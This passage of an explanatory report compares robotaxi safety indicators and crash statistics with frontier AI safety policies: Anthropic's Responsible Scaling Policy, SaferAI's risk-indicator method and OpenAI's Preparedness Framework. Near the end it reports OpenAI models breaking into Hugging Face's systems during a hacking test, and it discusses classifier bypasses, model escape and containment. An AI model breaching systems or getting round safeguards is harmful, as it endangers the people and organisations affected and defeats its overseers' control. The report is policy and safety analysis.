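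In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (GM, 2024). The crash had set Cruise back a year against its competitors, so it probably contributed to the decision, but GM did not give it as a reason.

### The same mistake at other companies

A good safety system would have made other companies check whether their own cars could make Cruise's mistake. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), by the former aviation safety researcher Bauranov, finds little sign of this. It reports that NHTSA's incident database shows robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets in the two years after the Cruise crash. In one case, eight months after the crash, a turning Waymo car struck a metal barrier and then started to pull over. The barrier caught on the car, which pushed it along and scraped five parked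 vehicles.

Bauranov does not say how many such cases there were or how many miles the cars had driven, so the cases cannot show whether the problem is common or getting worse. Moving after a collision is also not always a mistake, since a car may need to clear a dangerous spot. But the cases do show that the problem continued after Cruise's software update, which fixed only Cruise's cars.

NHTSA's recall powers help explain why. They apply to vehicles of the same design, which works for a faulty ignition switch but not for an unsafe behaviour that several companies have programmed separately. In aviation, a single crash can lead to action across the industry. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators found that its speed sensors had iced up and that the pilots had held the plane in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, other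 manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions, and pilots at airlines around the world had to take new stall training.

Bauranov wants NHTSA to have a similar power. When one company's cars showed a dangerous behaviour, the agency could order every operator to test for it, fix it and prove by a deadline that the fix worked. Each company would still write its own software. If indicators worked this way, companies would check their own safety cases for any claim found to be false in a competitor's. Such a system would need a common vocabulary for incidents, which the industry lacks, but one well-investigated failure could be enough to start it.

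### Waymo's record against human drivers

A count of crashes means little without the distance driven. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Crash rates per mile can be compared between fleets, and with the rate for human drivers on the same streets.

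Waymo publishes such a comparison for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It covers the 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
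| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records. The human figures cover passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

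Other problems are harder to correct. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from empty seats. Empty seats cannot explain the figures for people outside the car, however. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 93%. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found a reduction of 92%, so the advantage has persisted as the fleet has grown.

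Waymo produced both of these comparisons, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over roughly 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This advantage is smaller than the one Waymo reports for injuries, but still large.

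Bauranov warns that comparing robotaxis with human drivers may obscure failures peculiar to machines, and Koopman and Widen give examples that crash rates largely miss. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of which involved cars getting in the way of emergency crews. A fleet can therefore have a lower crash rate than human drivers even though a particular claim in its safety case is false, so the developer needs indicators for individual claims as well as an overall crash rate.

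### How many miles without a death?

The rarest outcomes take much longer to measure. Suppose that a fleet has deaths at a true rate of *r* per mile, and that each death is independent of the others. The chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

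After *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Bauranov gives the American death rate for 2025 as 1.1 per 100 million miles. To bring the upper bound down to that rate, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles (3 ÷ 1.1 × 100 million) without a death, compared with about 250 million at the higher 2024 rate. That would show only that the fleet was probably no more dangerous than average traffic. Even a fleet with half the average death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death.

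Waymo's total through June 2026 is almost exactly 273 million miles, but it includes deaths. Bauranov counts two in the first 200 million miles, as of February 2026, and calls this somewhat better than the human rate. The estimated rate of 1.0 per 100 million miles is slightly lower, but two deaths are too few to support a conclusion. With two events, the upper bound is about 6.3/*n*, or 3.1 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the national average. If nobody else died, the fleet would need a total of about 570 million miles to bring the bound down to the average. The national rate also includes freeways and every kind of vehicle, so it is a rougher comparison than Waymo's own benchmarks.

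A fleet can be compared with human drivers much sooner on events that happen more often. At the human rates in the table, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it was probably safer than human drivers on that measure. For injuries of any severity, it would need only about 800,000 miles without one.

By the same arithmetic, the record Cruise's chief executive was relying on was too short to show that the cars were safe for pedestrians, let alone that they would respond safely after hitting one. Cruise said the October crash was the first in which one of its driverless cars had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles. At the human rate implied by Waymo's figures, about 0.34 such crashes per million miles, the expected number in five million miles is 1.7. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about an 18% chance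 of no such crashes.

### Whether leading indicators predict crashes

If deaths take so long to measure, developers must rely on leading indicators. But even in driving, there is little evidence that these predict crashes. Simpson, a safety researcher at TRL, writes that automated vehicles have not yet produced enough data to link behaviour such as driving too close to others with collisions. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a near miss. The most widely used leading indicator has been the disengagement, when control passes from the software to a safety driver. It is a poor measure because a car tested in a crowded city centre will have more disengagements than the same car on a quiet motorway.

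The evidence is better for human drivers. Simpson notes that drivers who commit more traffic offences also have more collisions, and Arora and Li found more crashes on stretches of road with more hard braking. Simpson expects offences to predict crashes for automated vehicles too, but cautions that some measures may work differently for software.

Waymo's figures by city support this caution. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's San Francisco routes, 2.7 times their rate of 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The difference between Waymo's two rates could be chance, but a true gap as large as the human one would very probably have shown up in the data. A leading indicator that only reflected how dangerous a street was for human drivers would have been a misleading guide to where Waymo's cars would injure someone.

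The weak link between leading indicators and outcomes is a good reason to distrust any particular indicator, but developers with a crash record can test theirs. Waymo's data imply roughly 180 crashes with injuries. The company could check whether a candidate indicator, such as how often its cars enter the buffer zone around a pedestrian, was higher in the cities or software versions where injuries were more frequent. It could then adjust the threshold, as UL 4600 recommends. It would have to wait to do the same for the worst outcomes, because the data imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or death. Frontier AI developers have no comparable incident data, so they could not carry out even the check that Waymo could do now.

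Outsiders cannot yet check much either. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not near misses, sensor failures or emergency braking, so the public has data on lagging indicators but not leading ones. Bauranov proposes extending the reporting order to these events. Companies might game these figures too, but researchers could at least test whether the indicators predicted crashes.

### Acting on broken rules

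Regulators do not always have to wait for that evidence. Koopman and Widen describe a recall of a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The recall addressed a deliberate breach of traffic law, so nobody needed to work out how many rolling stops lead to a crash.

More recently, Bauranov reports that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in the 2025–26 school year. American law requires drivers to stop because children may be crossing, so each violation is a warning of a specific and serious danger. Calculating a violation rate would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. But the count alone is enough to refute a claim that the cars always stop for school buses, even if no child has been hurt.

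Legislators set this threshold for all drivers before robotaxis existed, and Waymo cannot raise it after a bad month. A rule like this still needs a good reason, but a regulator can enforce it without first calculating how many violations lead to an injury.

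## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Waymo must obey the law on school buses, whereas Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy itself and has revised it eight times. The policy is the best-known if-then commitment in AI. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if safeguards fell behind the models. In May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards because of one of the policy's thresholds, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, lists no newer version.

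### The original design

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The ASLs concern catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
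|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, as with a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be useful in practice, as with Claude 2 | Training to refuse harmful requests; security against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of replicating itself | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; expert testers must fail to get seriously dangerous help |
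| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Anthropic would define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic had to have the security measures in place before it trained a model at that level, since someone might steal the model, and the other measures in place before anyone used it. If the measures were not ready in time, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

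A model can become dangerous between tests. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would trigger at about a sixth of *D*, the effective compute at which the danger began. At worst, a model just below *D*/6 would trigger nothing at one test and reach about 0.67*D* by the next, still short of the danger point. With a threefold buffer, a model just below *D*/3 could pass one test and reach about 1.33*D* before the next.

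Anthropic also wrote down what it would do when a test triggered:

1. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, it would activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and study how dangerous the model was.
3. If the test turned out to have been too cautious, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.
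5. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

Step 3 resembles the recalibration that UL 4600 recommends, but Anthropic had no crashes to check its tests against. To conclude that a test was too cautious, it would have to rely on its own analysis of a model it wanted to keep training.

Anthropic did not follow all of this in the first year. It reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Version 2.0, in October 2024, removed the fixed buffer, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure, and allowed six months between rounds instead of three.

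Version 2.0 also replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This gave Anthropic more discretion over the evidence, but the company could not treat a lack of evidence as a pass.

### The ASL-3 activation

That duty mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3 protections. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. Its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need the protections, but it had improved enough on weapons-related tasks that Anthropic began preparing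 them for the next model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a controlled trial that provided part of the evidence. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

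*Primers • Claude 4* reports scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio, or uplift, was 2.53. Anthropic's threshold for acceptable risk was 2.8, and the company considered this result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's score. If each true score could lie anywhere within its margin, the uplift could range from 1.3 to 6.3. A trial this small could show that the model helped, but not whether the uplift was above or below 2.8. The control score also limits how high the uplift can go. As *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out, no model, however dangerous, could have produced a fivefold uplift, because that would require a score of 125%.

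Anthropic was also concerned because Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. The company was confident only that the model did not need ASL-4 protections. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

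Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the decision as a precaution that the company might reverse if further tests cleared the model. But according to the company's summary of its policy, a model needed stronger protections if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that it was far enough below the threshold. On that reading, the activation was compulsory. This rule is stricter than a driving indicator, where a safety claim is kept until a measurement violates it, because Anthropic had to act once it could no longer support the claim that the model was safe under the old protections.

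The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block answers that would help with a weapon. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which makes the theft easier to catch.

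Anthropic also revised the policy twice that spring. Version 2.1, in March, dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests before developing a model at the current one. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand any sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking a weapon would be more likely to trick the model than steal it, and that few employees could carry out a theft. That may be correct, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* attacked the company's record as news of the ASL-3 activation came out.

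### What version 3.0 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

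Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better ones. Most of the stronger measures for more capable models became recommendations, including security good enough to stop states from stealing the weights.

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that pass its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other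 cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with new duties to publish. It must issue a risk report every three to six months, explaining how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together. The report must give an overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models would pose much of that risk anyway. If it relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

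The other addition is a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which Anthropic grades in public. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Like a good indicator, the goal had a definite test and a deadline, but Anthropic both set it and judged whether it had been met.

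### Anthropic's reasons

The main argument is that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on how competitors and governments would respond to a pause. Anthropic would give up its position for little benefit if they ignored it, but the pause could reduce risk well beyond Anthropic's own models if it persuaded them that the danger was real.

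In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected a crossed threshold to serve as evidence that would move other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Robotaxi developers also change their software faster than they can evaluate it, but they can keep counting crashes.

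Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Federal action that might have provided this help had been slow, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic thought that defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply with them would defeat the purpose of the policy.

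A further reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that its models had crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, explain that declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Ambiguous tests make this problem worse, because staff can avoid the declaration without falsifying anything. They can ask for another study, or give more weight to the reassuring results, and each decision may look reasonable on its own.

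The ASL-3 activation is some evidence that the company could resist this incentive. Anthropic activated the safeguards even though the trial result was below the threshold. But it had spent months preparing them and could run them at what it later called reasonable cost. It is not known what Anthropic would have done if crossing a threshold had meant stopping work.

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic can report that a model is dangerous without automatically having to stop, which weakens the incentive to avoid such a report. For the same reason, the report now does less to protect people unless regulators, customers or the company's own board choose to act on it.

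### The debate over the dropped pause

Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity rather than for GovAI, at first disliked the change but later viewed it more favourably. However, they think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulation for breaking the old promise, and pausing would have been a credible sign that it took the danger seriously. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

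However, Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they note that its promise to do so always had an exception. Version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. A much broader exception, in a footnote to the second version, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. They still think it could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models.

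Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper set out the general idea of if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

Anthropic had encouraged that impression. It told the British government that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", and Williams and Freund fault it for not correcting people who took the pause as binding. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong made a similar point about Karnofsky's 2024 paper, which promised delay "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where others did not delay. But the same paper warned that voluntary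 commitments might end up constraining only responsible companies, so the problem that Anthropic now cites was already known in 2024.

Other critics were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the revision as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments that included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. The Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the change.

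The critics are right that Anthropic gave up something valuable, since even a promise with exceptions makes it harder to go ahead. But reinstating the old wording would not make it easier to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it would again give Anthropic a reason not to declare that one had. Reinstating it would help most if someone other than Anthropic made that judgment.

### The policy as a driving indicator

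Version 1.0 looks much like an indicator under UL 4600. The claim is that a model is too weak to need ASL-3 safeguards, the measurement is a test score, and a score above the threshold refutes the claim. However, the measurement covers less than it would in driving. A count of buffer-zone entries reflects the whole vehicle in use, including the systems meant to prevent those entries. Anthropic's trial used a model without its safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability but doesn't measure how well the safeguards on the released product work.

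The 2023 policy left less to judgement than the ladder of restrictions that Ratiu and colleagues describe. It specified that Anthropic would stop training until the safeguards were ready, which should have made it harder to argue for an exception in a crisis, as Cruise's chief executive did. Under version 3.0, Anthropic leaves most of the decision about how to respond until the time comes, and explains it in a risk report.

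Companies that follow UL 4600 also set their own thresholds. Anthropic differs in that nobody else enforces its policy, whereas California's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend Cruise's permits whether or not Cruise agreed that its cars were unsafe. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. These checks are real but all internal, and they did not stop Anthropic from removing its most notable commitment before ever having to keep it.

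Anthropic's policy would benefit from Denney and Pai's rule of judging performance against the original requirement even after practice has changed. Anthropic already does part of this. It publishes old versions of the policy with a log of changes, and its risk reports must cover whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations and whether it meets the matching standards. Readers can therefore compare what the company does with what it thinks everyone should do. But Anthropic can also revise the recommendations, and it doesn't have to report how a new model would have fared under the 2023 rules.

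In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers needed to go more slowly.

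Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can slow down without waiting for its competitors, at least for a while, which weakens the collective action argument against short pauses. It is much weaker evidence that thresholds work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and presented it as a voluntary step, not a response to a crossed threshold, and Anthropic decides how long it lasts.

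## Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Anthropic's 2023 policy matched each level of ability with safeguards but gave no figure for how much risk could remain with those safeguards in place. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a figure and works backwards to the safeguards. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and their method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

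The method uses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator shows how large a source of risk is, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator shows how well a safeguard works, such as how often people trick the model into giving forbidden help. The developer pairs thresholds for the two in an if-then commitment. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold.

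### From a risk tolerance to a pair of thresholds

The developer begins with a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept. Ideally, the tolerance combines probability and severity, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. If severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario and quantify only its probability. One example in the paper is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

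The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a much stricter limit for aircraft, requiring catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process, and that companies should publish their own until then. The safeguards a company settles for imply a tolerance even if it doesn't publish one, but outsiders can't see what it is.

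The next step is to build a risk model, which breaks a route to harm into steps and estimates the probability of each. Nuclear engineers do this with diagrams that trace events forward from a fault or causes backward from an accident. In AI, most of the steps have happened too rarely to estimate their probabilities from past cases, so Campos and colleagues would ask experts. For example, a panel might judge which hacking tasks a model must be able to complete before it adds 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Those tasks would then form a test whose scores correspond to estimated changes in real-world risk.

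The risk model connects the tolerance to the two thresholds, so fixing any two of the three determines the third. A more capable model needs better safeguards to stay within the same tolerance. If the developer cannot meet the safeguard target, it must pause development until it can.

Campos and colleagues want targets for three kinds of safeguard. Containment measures protect the model from theft and keep it from escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters on requests and answers, limit misuse and accidents. Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for a language model, so developers could set an assurance target but had no way to meet it.

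Most of this work should happen before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and staff are under less commercial pressure when no release date is near.

### A worked example

In the paper's fictional example of a pair, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must maintain RAND's third security level to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Campos and colleagues do not show the calculation, and they acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish. The calculation below keeps their tolerance and test score but replaces the safeguard against theft with one against misuse. All its other inputs are illustrative.

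1. The developer will accept at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model to cause $500 million in damage.

2. Experts estimate that 20 criminal groups a year will seriously try.

3. They also estimate that unrestricted help from a model scoring 60% adds one percentage point to each group's chance of success.

4. Without safeguards, the chance that the model enables at least one such attack in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

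5. Suppose the safeguards let a share *s* of the groups through. The yearly risk is then about 20 × *s* × 0.01, which equals 1% when *s* is 0.05.

Under the resulting commitment, if a model scores 60%, the safeguards must stop at least 95% of the groups that try. This target would change if the estimates changed.

| Situation | Groups per year | Added chance of success per group | Share the safeguards must stop |
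|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 20 | 1 point | 95% |
| A more capable model | 20 | 2 points | 97.5% |
| More criminals use AI | 40 | 1 point | 97.5% |
| The experts' figure was ten times too high | 20 | 0.1 points | 50% |
| The experts' figure was ten times too low | 20 | 10 points | 99.5% |

The developer can test the safeguards fairly quickly. If 59 independent attempts by testers as skilled as the criminals all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 95% of such attempts. But real attempts are not independent, because criminals share what works. If somebody published a trick that defeated the safeguards every time, the risk would return to about 18% per year until the developer fixed the problem. The developer therefore has to keep measuring after release, for instance by counting the conversations each month in which users got around the safeguards.

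The experts' figure is much harder to test. If it is off by a factor of ten, the target should be either 50% or 99.5%, depending on the direction of the error, and no affordable experiment would show which is right.

### Indicators outside the model

In the third row of the table, the risk doubles even though the model has not changed. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to also watch external indicators, such as growing criminal use of language models and improvements in the software that people build around them. A model that was safe enough at release may need stronger safeguards a year later because more people know how to misuse it.

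After release, a developer can also search its own records for real incidents, which are closer to harm than any test score. A count of these incidents is the measure in the proposal most like a crash rate. The developer could commit in advance to adding safeguards if the number of cyberattacks caused by language models passed a set threshold, since this would suggest that the original risk model was too optimistic.

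A company's count of misuse would be less reliable than a crash rate. Its records show only the misuse it recognises, much as a car records only the pedestrians it detects, and they do not cover other companies' models or copies that people run on their own computers. The count could fall because there was less crime or because criminals had become better at disguising their requests.

### How the companies scored

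*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI researchers published in December 2025 and have since revised, grades twelve company policies against this method. It uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Within each area, the graders gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving a firm commitment more credit than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

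OpenAI scored 33% overall, just behind Anthropic. Indicators and thresholds belong to risk analysis, where companies scored between 5% and 28%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 39% in this area, compared with 75% in governance. Copying each other would therefore help companies much less with setting thresholds than with governance.

| What the graders looked for | What they found |
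|---|---|
| A risk tolerance that combines probability and severity | No company scored above 10% |
| Numerical thresholds for key risk indicators | 8 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Monitoring of risks outside the model | 10 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| Targets for assurance processes | 8 of 12 scored 0% |
| Reasons why the paired thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | No company scored above 50% |

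Companies did better on security targets written in words. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 90% for tying detailed security requirements to capability levels.

SaferAI graded companies against its own proposal, and Campos, Papadatos and Murray worked on both papers. It had also helped G42 write its policy, which came third with 24%. The graders disclose both facts. A low score therefore partly reflects weaknesses in a company's written risk management and partly its differences from SaferAI's approach.

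The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The SaferAI graders say they counted only written commitments, while other assessments include safety research and reports on individual models. They also did not judge whether a threshold was set at the right level, so a company could earn a good score for one that was far too high.

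These problems affect the totals more than the individual gaps. For example, the graders found no policy that sets a measurable limit on how often safeguards against misuse may fail, and anyone can check this by reading the twelve documents.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

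| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
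| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI gives two signs that a model has fully automated AI research. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Unlike a crash rate, this lagging indicator measures a speed-up rather than harm. It would still come late, because OpenAI would have built several new generations before the indicator was met, at its example pace of four weeks per generation.

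OpenAI sets a score in advance for each of its automated tests, but reaching that score does not automatically mean a model has crossed the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, and the company's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI also commits to choosing a metric and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which amounts to a key control indicator, but the framework does not specify these thresholds.

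If another company releases a model at one of these thresholds without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI relax its own. OpenAI must do so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's earlier policies included a similar exception.

The largest gap concerned Critical models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to them. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

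### The first Critical model

OpenAI needed those safeguards in August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Other OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run.

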